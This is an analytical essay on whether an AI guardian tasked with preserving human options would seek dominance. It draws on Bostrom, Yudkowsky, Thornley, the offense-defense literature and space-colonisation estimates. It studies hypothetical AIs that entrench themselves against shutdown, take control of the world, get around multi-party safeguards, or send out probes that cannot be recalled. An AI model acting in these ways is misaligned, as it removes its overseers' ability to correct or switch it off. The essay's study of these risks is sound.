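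Suppose the robot can either do everything for a person or teach them to manage alone. If it does everything, the person has five bits of power while it runs and none after it fails, because they have forgotten how to do things themselves. If it teaches them, they have four bits while it runs and three afterwards. A robot that expects to run forever does everything, because that adds 1/32 per step to the total it is minimising, while teaching adds 1/16. If the robot has a 1% chance of permanent failure at each step, it teaches instead, because teaching adds about 9 to the total and doing everything adds about 51.

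This also makes the robot easier to remove. A person who has learned to manage alone loses one bit of power when the robot goes, compared with five for a dependent person. That difference alone makes the robot accept a chance of destruction about twenty times as high. But the person who can manage alone has somewhat less power while the robot is working.

The robot must also believe it can't change the chance of failure. If it thought backups or guards would make failure less likely, the assumption would give it a new reason to entrench itself.

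In a stronger version, the robot assumes that it may become corrupted and start minimising human power. A destroy button is then valuable as protection against the robot's later self. Suppose the person has five bits of power while the robot runs and two without it, and the robot expects a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of turning hostile and leaving the person with no power. If the person would destroy a hostile robot at once, the robot accepts about a 1 in 175 chance per step that they will destroy it while it still works properly, compared with 1 in 3,000 before.

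But this works only if the hostile robot can't disable the button first. The robot would have to give up control of the button while it was still on the person's side, so a binding commitment could help people remove it. Heitzig and Potham describe both versions of the remedy in an appendix but don't test them.

### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that, under fairly ordinary conditions, agents that prefer the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so. This is a problem for a guardian that plans for people's long-term options. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between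 futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would prefer two productive days to two wasted ones, but it would have no preference between running for two days and running for three, even if someone made one of them slightly better. When it didn't know how long it would run, it would plan well for each possibility without giving anything up to change the odds. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have greatly reduced performance. With a guardian, some of that loss would fall on the people it was protecting, because it would let them switch it off even if a threat that only it could stop was about to arrive.

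## Does protecting humanity from rivals require one dominant AI?

Some writers think humanity will face threats that only a single power, strong enough to overrule everyone else, could reliably stop. If they are right, even an AI that only had to keep human options above a low minimum would have a reason to seek dominance. Their argument has three premises:

1. Sooner or later, some actor will be able to close off humanity's options permanently.
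2. Defenders can't stop every attempt unless they control who gets dangerous capabilities.
3. Only a dominant system could exercise that control.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

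Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A few people would use such a weapon out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and the threat of punishment or death wouldn't stop them. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they could plausibly make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

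The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. The second gap would matter if, for example, a new weapon let whichever state struck first destroy its enemy safely, because ordinary leaders might then start a war out of fear.

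Bostrom's general remedy is near-total surveillance and effective global governance. In one scenario, everyone wears a neckband with cameras and microphones, AI screens the footage, and officers intervene when it shows suspicious activity. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom adds that one superpower could in theory provide the global governance if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. A dominant AI could presumably do the same.

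Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks nobody should confidently reject it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

The hypothesis also doesn't establish the first premise. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills 15% of the world's population, or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Either would be among the worst events in history, but the survivors could rebuild and might keep most of their long-term options. The case for a dominant guardian needs a stronger hypothesis about permanent losses. Bostrom defines one but mostly sets it aside.

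### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky worries mainly about rival superintelligences, which could cause permanent losses. He uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that improves humanity's long-term prospects so much that the old dangers no longer determine the outcome. The wiki page *Pivotal act* gives the stock example of building self-replicating nanosystems and using them only to melt all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Nobody could then build a hostile superintelligence, at least until someone made more chips.

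An AI that did this one thing and then stopped might be much safer than an AI that ran the world. But chip factories can resume production. Either the AI must also destroy the factories and watch for new ones indefinitely, or people must use the delay to find a lasting solution.

### A hundred attempts

The second premise rests on the idea that a defender must succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose that 100 groups each make one attempt to close off humanity's options, and that defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that they stop them all is

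0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A defence that stops each attempt 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 100, it would have to stop each one about 99.99% of the time.

This calculation assumes that defenders have one chance to stop each attempt, that every success is permanent and that nobody gives up in advance. Changing any of these assumptions makes a large difference:

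| What changes | Chance of avoiding permanent loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% |
| Defenders add a second layer that also stops 99% of attempts, independently of the first | 99% |
| The second layer has similar weaknesses, so it stops only 90% of the attempts that beat the first | 90% |
| People recover fully from nine successful attacks in ten | 90% |
| The loss is permanent only if three or more attacks succeed | 92% |
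| Deterrence persuades 90 of the 100 groups not to try | 90% |

These measures also reinforce each other. If deterrence leaves ten attempts, two independent layers of defense together let through one attempt in 10,000, and people recover from nine in ten successful attempts, the chance of avoiding permanent loss is 99.99%.

However, threats to humanity's options recur. If a hundred new groups try every year, the two independent layers that gave 99% protection for one year give only 37% over a century. The three measures combined still give 99% over that century.

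Each measure also has a weak point. Two layers of defence that rely on the same software may fail together. Recovery is impossible after an attack that leaves no survivors. Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of such people might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because a few people could cause a catastrophe with a sufficiently destructive technology. Still, the calculation doesn't support the second premise by itself, because defenders need to control who gets dangerous capabilities only if their other measures are too weak.

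### How the offense-defense balance changes

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance can change as both sides invest more, although people often treat it as a fixed feature of a technology.

If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an attacker will go around it, as Germany went around France's Maginot Line in 1940. If the country doubles its spending and finishes the wall, its defence becomes much more than twice as good.

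Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them, and the defender makes enough effort to find and fix *D*. If neither side's discoveries depend on the other's, and neither number exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to be left with

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker has 10 × 0.9 = 9 usable flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back down to 9, and if each finds all 100, none are left. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

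The model leaves out new flaws, which programmers add all the time, and it covers only one round of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that if AI tools lead both sides to find the same flaws, defenders benefit because they will have fixed more of the flaws attackers find.

In some kinds of conflict, defenders never catch up. If defenders fire two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, one missile in 100 gets through. If both sides fire ten times as many, ten times as many missiles get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch a solid wall of interceptors, partly because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover and each could deal with several attackers in turn.

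A dominant guardian would be most useful if attackers keep their advantage no matter how much defenders spend. If more investment eventually gives defenders the advantage, a guardian could help people through the dangerous middle period before that happens by finding and fixing weaknesses, without controlling anyone.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

Events in 2026 were a partial test of this idea. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In effect, a company controlled who got a dangerous capability and gave defenders a head start.

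The model of software flaws shows why a head start is valuable. Suppose a new AI tool can find 80 of a program's 100 flaws, while older tools find 10. If only attackers have the new tool, they can expect 80 × 0.9 = 72 usable flaws. If defenders use it first and attackers get it later, the number falls to 80 × 0.2 = 16.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June, distinguishing finding flaws from writing exploits, programs that take advantage of them. On about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase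 may partly reflect increased spending on the search.

Mythos Preview found much less in curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. The model reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. We would expect this result if defenders had already found most of curl's flaws, but one program can't establish a general pattern.

How much damage the model could have done is also uncertain. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn, a journalist who covered the tests, reported that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

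Defenders had only a short head start. By mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI judged that the version of Mythos Preview given to defenders was well ahead of the standard GPT-5.5, and said some comparisons had used an earlier, weaker version. Even so, a seven-month lead over the trend isn't long for organisations that may have thousands of old systems to repair. Epoch AI concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

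Project Glasswing somewhat supports the second premise, because limiting access to the model gave defenders time. It counts against the third, because Anthropic could limit access without dominating anyone. But limiting access worked only because few companies could build such a model, and it stopped being enough once a competitor had one. Keeping the capability from attackers for decades would require power over every company that could develop it and over the governments backing them.

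### From software to germs and armies

Defenders have unusual advantages in software. Once someone has fixed a flaw, they can send the fix to millions of computers almost for free, and a company can often restore damaged files from a backup. Human bodies are harder to protect because nobody can fix their weaknesses overnight or reverse a death.

Bostrom describes a pathogen that five moderately skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions after a single release. Recovery and deterrence would do little against a few determined groups with such a weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, so their results for software don't settle whether more investment would eventually favour defenders against pathogens. But a pathogen takes time to spread, which gives people a chance to detect it, and making one may require materials that a few suppliers can control.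 Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines.

In war, a moderate advantage for attackers may be worse than a very strong one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because they can then keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When attackers have a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly. Even a short war would be a bad outcome, though, if it left one side in permanent control.

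We can therefore infer little from the cybersecurity evidence about the threats that best fit the first premise. That evidence does show that the answer can depend on the kind of threat, so an AI that needed unusual powers to stop pandemics wouldn't necessarily need them to protect computers.

### Competing with rivals instead of ruling them

People might keep most of their options even if hostile AIs existed. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagines that an AI with its own goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. A mathematical argument he credits to Jessica Taylor divides humanity into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, for example by copying its strategy, by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans can expect to keep 99% of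 the total.

If this is right, humans need AI systems about as good as their rivals' and a large share of resources, but they don't need to eliminate every rival. But the assumption can fail in several ways. People may be unable to build AIs that pursue human goals as effectively as a hostile AI pursues its own. A rival might get a head start in claiming space and make its lead permanent. And a hostile AI could threaten to release a plague that kills people but leaves machines unharmed, a strategy humans couldn't copy. The argument from symmetry also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, but carrying out a threat like this could destroy what both sides want.

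Strategy-stealing works best when defence is strong, so one response is to strengthen defence. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed this in 2023 under the name "defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that help everyone protect themselves, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease and software mathematically proven to work as intended. None of these requires anyone to decide who is trustworthy enough to rule. Bostrom had earlier proposed something similar, developing protective technologies sooner and dangerous ones later.

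Defensive acceleration would reduce a guardian's reasons to take control, because it improves humanity's odds without moving any options from people to an AI. A guardian could do much of the research. But some threats may have no affordable defence, and Bostrom warns that changing the order of inventions doesn't solve a problem if attackers still have the advantage once technology is fully developed.

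In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepts that humanity may need a major change of course but argues that many people and institutions could make it together. That would take more coordination than a single pivotal act but involve less extreme risks. For example, instead of one AI melting every GPU, governments could license large computing centres while chip makers tracked sales and insurers refused to cover unsafe projects.

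A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* similarly complains that looking for pivotal acts pushes people towards heroic actions, though people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. Yudkowsky replied under Critch's essay that a plan can sound less frightening only because it is vague. If the process ends with drones enforcing a worldwide ban, someone will control the drones, and we should ask whether that ruler will stay friendly. Yudkowsky said he used the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how scary such plans are.

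This challenge is fair but applies most strongly to processes that end in worldwide enforcement. Governments that inspect one another's computing centres could still disagree and withdraw. Their ability to withdraw would make the agreement less reliable, but it would also leave each government some protection from the others.

### Deterrence between states

States might also prevent dominance by threatening whoever tries to achieve it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to bombing its computing centres. States that expected this response would be deterred from trying. The idea is based on Cold War deterrence, in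 which each superpower could still strike back after a surprise attack.

If one state tried to build a dominant AI guardian, a rival state couldn't easily check that the AI's mandate was to preserve everyone's options and not just those of the state that built it. Even if the mandate were genuine, the rival would still lose control over its own defence. The attempt to build a guardian could therefore cause the kind of war that the guardian was supposed to prevent.

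Deterrence has weaknesses. States must notice a dangerous project in time and know where to strike, which gives its builders a reason to hide their computers or spread them out. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless project. And threats against computing centres wouldn't deter a small group with a pathogen. Deterrence between states might prevent some wars without a dominant AI, but people who can't be deterred would require other defences.

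### One guardian or several

Perhaps only another superintelligence could prevent a hostile one from gaining a decisive advantage. Joe Carlsmith finds this hypothesis plausible enough to worry about but not obviously true. Even if it is true, the protector doesn't have to be a single dominant AI. Several AIs could restrain one another. But they could also take over together, so a group of AIs protects people only if something prevents them from colluding.

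Whether several guardians are safer than one depends on the offense-defense balance. Suppose each guardian has a 5% chance of going wrong. With five of them, and failures that are independent:

- If any one guardian can close off humanity's options before the others can stop it, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.
- If at least three must go wrong before the others lose the ability to stop them, the chance is about 0.1%.

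A single guardian, at 5%, is safer than five in the first case and much more dangerous in the second. If all five are copies of the same model, they may share a fault, and the chance is again close to 5%.

Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would create a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, because the government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A dominant guardian with a slightly mistaken measure of human options might end progress in the same way. Other states can learn from one country's bad policy, but if the same policy applied worldwide, there would be no outsiders to point out the mistake.

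Suppose a dominant guardian stops 99 of the 100 groups in the earlier example from getting the means to try, so that only one makes an attempt. Humanity then has a 99% chance of surviving the outside threats, but it also faces some chance *f* that the guardian itself closes off humanity's options. The overall chance of avoiding permanent loss is 0.99 × (1 − *f*). Dominance is better than the basic defence, which succeeds 37% of the time, as long as *f* is below about 63%. To be better than a mixed defence that succeeds 90% of the time, it needs an *f* below about 9%.

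People who can't verify the guardian's aim might reasonably put *f* at 20% and prefer the mixed defence, while a guardian sure of its own aim might put *f* near zero and seek dominance. A guardian that maximised human options would be especially likely to act on such a small expected improvement. A guardian required to keep the risk of permanent loss below 10% could accept a slightly better version of the mixed defence and leave people in control.

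Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that no dominant AI could stay unified. Any large system needs specialised parts, such as separate data centres or departments, and these develop their own interests. An outside enemy can force the parts to cooperate, but a power that ruled everything would have none, so its parts would eventually fight over control and abandon their original values. The essay adds that researchers spent years trying and failing to find mathematical designs that would guarantee stable agents.

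That failure doesn't prove that stable agents are impossible. Most of the essay's other examples come from human minds and institutions, which can't copy themselves or inspect their own workings as an AI might. The argument is more convincing as a reason to doubt that dominance would bring permanent safety. If a guardian disarmed everyone else and then split into warring factions, people would be unprotected and unable to defend themselves.

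### Blocking power and general rule

Arguments for dominance often conflate the power to block a few catastrophic actions with the power to run the world. Bostrom argues only for the ability to suppress actions that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, and to settle disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation. His argument doesn't extend to power over taxes, religion or what people do with a valley.

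The earlier version of the lever example assumed that each of the ten controls added the same amount of safety. Suppose instead that one control determines who can obtain the equipment for making deadly pathogens, and that taking it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50% to 80%. Each of the other nine adds only 2 percentage points. Taking the first control raises the expected total from 5 bits to 9 × 0.8 = 7.2. Taking a second lowers it to 8 × 0.82, or about 6.6, so even a guardian that maximised human options would take only one control.

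But the power to enforce one rule everywhere may be hard to separate from other powers. To make sure nobody has a hidden laboratory, the guardian might need to watch every building. To enforce the rule against a state that refuses, it would need to be able to defeat that state's army. A guardian with those abilities, even one with a narrow mandate, could take the other nine controls whenever it liked, so people would hold them only with its permission.

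Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency, because a dangerous discovery could spread online within hours or days, while the system would take years to set up. Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future ruler could switch on. One safeguard is to require permission from several independent parties before the system can operate, and to show each party only the information it needs.

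The same safeguard could apply to a guardian. For example, it might monitor orders for dangerous DNA but be unable to stop one until two of three separate bodies agreed. Different people would maintain its computers. It would sometimes act too late, especially if an attack took only minutes, but people could take back its power without its cooperation. A guardian that maximised human options would have a reason to get around the safeguard whenever it expected the delay to eliminate more options than the safeguard protected.

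## Does keeping humanity's long-term options open mean claiming space early?

Outer space could give a guardian a reason to gather power even if everyone on Earth were safe. Almost all the matter and energy that humanity could use lies beyond Earth. The expansion of the universe carries some of it out of reach every year, and a rival might claim much of the rest. If losing resources means losing options, a guardian that plans for the distant future should apparently send out spacecraft as soon as it can. It would then need mines, factories and energy supplies far larger than any government has controlled.

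### Three galaxies a year

Gravity binds our galaxy and 54 neighbours into what astronomers call the Local Group. Every other group of galaxies is moving away from us at an increasing speed. A ship could never reach a galaxy that is far enough away, even at the speed of light.

Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that something leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Each year its radius shrinks by about one light year, putting about three more galaxies out of reach.

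| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the Local Group |

Delaying expansion into space by a century puts about 300 galaxies out of reach, or roughly one part in 50 million of the reachable volume. These galaxies are at the edge of that volume, and even light would take more than 100 billion years to reach them. A guardian that planned only a few centuries ahead would have no reason to care about them.

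Faster spacecraft would let people reach far more of the universe than an early start would. At a tenth of the speed of light, people could reach only a thousandth as much matter as at light speed. Ord notes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by one part in five billion.

Stars also burn fuel while people wait, but starlight carries away less than 0.1% of their mass. A civilisation that could get energy from the rest, for example by dropping matter into black holes, would lose little by waiting. Using resources late may even be better, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy as the universe cools. The same energy might allow a trillion times as much computation in 500 billion years, though Ord treats that figure as an upper limit and other researchers have questioned the idea. Still, a guardian could have good reasons to claim resources early and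 leave them unused.

All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If the acceleration stopped, people might be able to reach an unlimited number of galaxies. If dark energy grew denser, expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and people would have much less time.

### A launch powered by six hours of sunlight

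Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send self-copying machines to every reachable galaxy. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mining machines, which turn the planet into more panels and put them in orbit around the Sun. Because each batch of panels speeds up the mining, the machines dismantle the planet in about 31 years, most of it in the last four. The panels form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors that captures much of the Sun's output.

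The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket to slow it down on arrival and a 30-gram machine that can build copies of itself from local material.

| Rocket | Mass of each probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
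| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because these probes coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,000 years. None of this technology exists, but Armstrong and Sandberg chose designs that known physics allows and that resemble natural processes, such as an acorn growing into a tree.

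If a future civilisation could launch all its colonising probes in an afternoon, people could spend thousands of years deciding what to do and still lose almost nothing to the expansion of the universe. But that speed would also make rivals more dangerous, because a rival with a Dyson swarm could launch its own probes just as quickly.

### A century's delay against a small change in risk

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of space around the Local Group, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom still concludes that safety matters more than speed, because a delay loses a tiny share of the possible lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. He calculates that cutting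 the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. The wiki page *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand, rather than from expanding late.

Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving and settling space well. By Ord's figures, delaying settlement by a century is worthwhile if it raises that chance to anything above 50.000001%. Almost any serious safety measure would probably raise it by more than that.

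Bostrom's argument is about total well-being, whereas a guardian looks after options, so how much a lost galaxy matters to it depends on how it counts options. If people could put each galaxy to either of two uses, independently of the others, each galaxy would provide one bit of choice, and a year's delay would lose three bits out of 20 billion. If people only wanted to pick one galaxy to live in, they would have about 34 bits, and a year's delay would lose less than a billionth of a bit. Both losses are a tiny fraction of the total, but a guardian that maximised options would still want to avoid them if waiting brought no benefit.

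The answer also depends on whose options count. Bostrom points out that people who care only about those who exist now, or who will exist whatever we do, can't simply put safety first, because a century's delay would leave nearly everyone alive today with no chance of benefiting. They would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty of people dying of old age. An AI that protected only living people's options would probably give medicine much higher priority than spacecraft, since no probe could reach another large galaxy for millions of years.

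A guardian that puts safety first could still be ambitious. It could treat control over everyone on Earth as a safety measure. It might see space settlements the same way because, as Ord notes, a civilisation spread across many stars is much better at surviving local disasters. A guardian that only had to keep options above a minimum might want a few distant settlements as insurance, but it would have little reason to claim 20 billion galaxies.

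### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

A guardian that cared only about Earth might still expand into space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe a universe made up of separate regions. An agent acts in each region and can move resources between them. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region:

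*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ.

The agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same value to whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it takes and produces some extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than was used to make them.

They prove that if extra resources from a region the agent is indifferent to would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan takes them. This also holds if the agent cares about that region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Suppose people would mildly prefer to leave the Moon alone, and a guardian scores the worst damage to it as a loss of 2. If lunar metal would improve the guardian's score for Earth by 3, every optimal plan includes mining the Moon.

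Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and it cares about some regions more than others. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to get one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere to change, the agent burns all the cells, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about. In a region it does care about, it burns or changes every 0, except perhaps one. The agent therefore alters even the regions it cares about, and a guardian with a slightly wrong measure of human options might rearrange Earth in the same way.

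The model assumes that extra resources can never hurt the agent. That's doubtful for a guardian, because its resources might frighten people into attacking it, or might count as a loss of human control. The model also assumes that the agent knows what every plan will lead to, and it includes other agents only as part of the surroundings. The theorem applies only if more resources would improve the agent's score. A guardian that only had to keep human options above some minimum, and was already certain of doing so, would gain nothing by mining the Moon.

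### When a head start could be permanent

The universe expands slowly enough that people could take millions of years to decide whether to claim space, but competition might force them to decide within a few years. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so far more energy is available beyond it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a country or company that reached those resources first could turn a temporary technological lead into an enormous material one without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. They compare this to Russia, which used better weapons to increase its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and is still powerful largely because of that land.

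The online essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a short lead in building a Dyson swarm could grow. In its model, the leader's first solar collectors multiply 80-fold in four years. If the leader spent $500 million at the start, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. If the rival didn't catch up and both expanded at the same rate until they filled the space around the Sun, the leader would end up with about 99% of it. The leader could also build closer to the Sun and shade its rivals' collectors. It might be able to disguise the project as asteroid mining for a few years.

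One reader of the essay argued that any group able to build self-copying factories would already be racing to use them on Earth, so nobody would give a rival a year's head start. Another thought growth on Earth might decide the contest before space mattered, and the author agreed this was possible. A third compared today's space companies to a medieval blacksmith trying to build a modern battery factory, and said an effort large enough to close that gap couldn't stay secret. The author also called the estimate of 20 to 60 years to build a swarm a subjective opinion.

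SpaceX already launches nearly 80% of all the payload that goes into space, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). This lead would matter less once machines could build things from asteroids, because material already in space doesn't need a launch. But a podcast from Forethought lists other advantages of moving first, including access to scarce orbital slots and more chances to learn from mistakes.

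Whoever first reaches a star system beyond our own may be able to keep it permanently. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. A later, faster probe could overtake a slow one, but a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light would keep most of its head start because no pursuer could go much faster.

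Racing to claim space is also risky because, to compete, a guardian might have to use up much of what it wanted to save. The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* applies evolutionary reasoning to space colonisation. Settlers who use their resources to launch the next wave will reach new places before settlers who stop to enjoy what they have, so the frontier ends up with those who put the most resources into speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly warn that competition rewards whoever is most willing to grab resources and cut corners on safety.

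The rivals might also be aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. Nobody has seen any sign of them, so they may be very rare. In a model by Hanson and colleagues, civilisations that expand early fill the space around them and prevent later ones from arising. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox* reports a related argument that humans are among the first 1% of civilisations of their kind. If so, a century's delay would make almost no difference to competition with aliens. Early human expansion might stop other civilisations from existing, but a guardian concerned only with human options wouldn't count that as a loss.

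### Does a claim keep options open?

Claiming a galaxy can protect people's options only if they can still decide what to do with it. Once self-copying machines have taken its planets apart, nobody can choose to leave it untouched. The claim may also determine who owns the galaxy and what kind of society will live there.

Distance makes these decisions hard to correct. By Ord's figures, a traveller more than about 8.2 billion light years away could never get a message home, and only about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies are closer than that. People on Earth could choose the instructions for a probe to a more distant galaxy, but they would never find out what it did there. The probe's descendants would have plenty of options, but whether those count as human options depends on who or what they are.

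A guardian could instead reserve galaxies without using them, by sending probes that keep rivals out and otherwise wait for orders. If the probes averaged 99% of light speed, a message that left Earth more than 100 million years later could still reach even the furthest one. People could therefore take a million years to decide what they wanted before sending their answer.

But people would have to trust the probes to obey, because no one could force a machine billions of light years away to hand over a galaxy. They would hold these options only with the machine's permission. Reserving galaxies would also make the guardian extremely hard to remove, because switching it off on Earth wouldn't stop the probes already on their way. A guardian that maximised human options and was confident of its own obedience would see little wrong with this, and would probably reserve as much as it could as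 soon as it feared a rival. A guardian that was only forbidden to reduce human options could not settle a galaxy on its own initiative, because that would remove the option of leaving the galaxy alone, but the guardian would let someone else settle it.

People could also agree that nobody may claim anything yet. This keeps every use of a galaxy open, including leaving it unused, and requires no probes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, whether by declaration, use or occupation, but is much less clear about taking resources. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* notes that American law allows companies to mine asteroids, and argues that no law prevents anyone from seizing power by building a Dyson swarm.

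MacAskill and Moorhouse propose stricter rules. Missions beyond the Solar System would need broad international consent, and countries might need UN approval to use resources in space. Some rules could take effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1% the size of Earth's. They expect countries to make major new agreements about space by around 2027. The last significant agreement has lasted nearly 60 years with little change.

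There are good reasons to agree early. A speaker on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, observed that all humans are still on one planet or just above it, and that people may eventually be too spread out to coordinate. Countries also don't yet know who will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but that the winner will lose interest in sharing once the race is over. A guardian that valued galaxies only as places to choose from would strongly prefer the guarantee, at about 32 expected bits against 7, while one that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent.

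An agreement works only if people can detect and stop anyone who breaks it. At present that would be easy. Making the antimatter fuel for one of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes and accelerating the probe would take about as much energy as humanity uses in three days, which would be hard to hide. A guardian could watch for such launches without owning any asteroids. Once someone had built a Dyson swarm, though, the same launch would use a tiny fraction of the energy the swarm produces in a second. Inspectors would then have to control the swarm's launch systems to enforce the agreement, or prevent anyone from building a swarm at all.

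## Does it help to make option preservation a limit on the AI's own conduct?

So far, a guardian has had reason to gather power because it had to secure some result, such as defeating a rival or keeping a galaxy available. A side constraint limits the AI's own conduct without requiring it to secure any result. If an AI's only instruction about human options is never to reduce them itself, money and weapons don't help it comply. Moral philosophers have argued about such rules for decades, and many of their arguments apply to AI.

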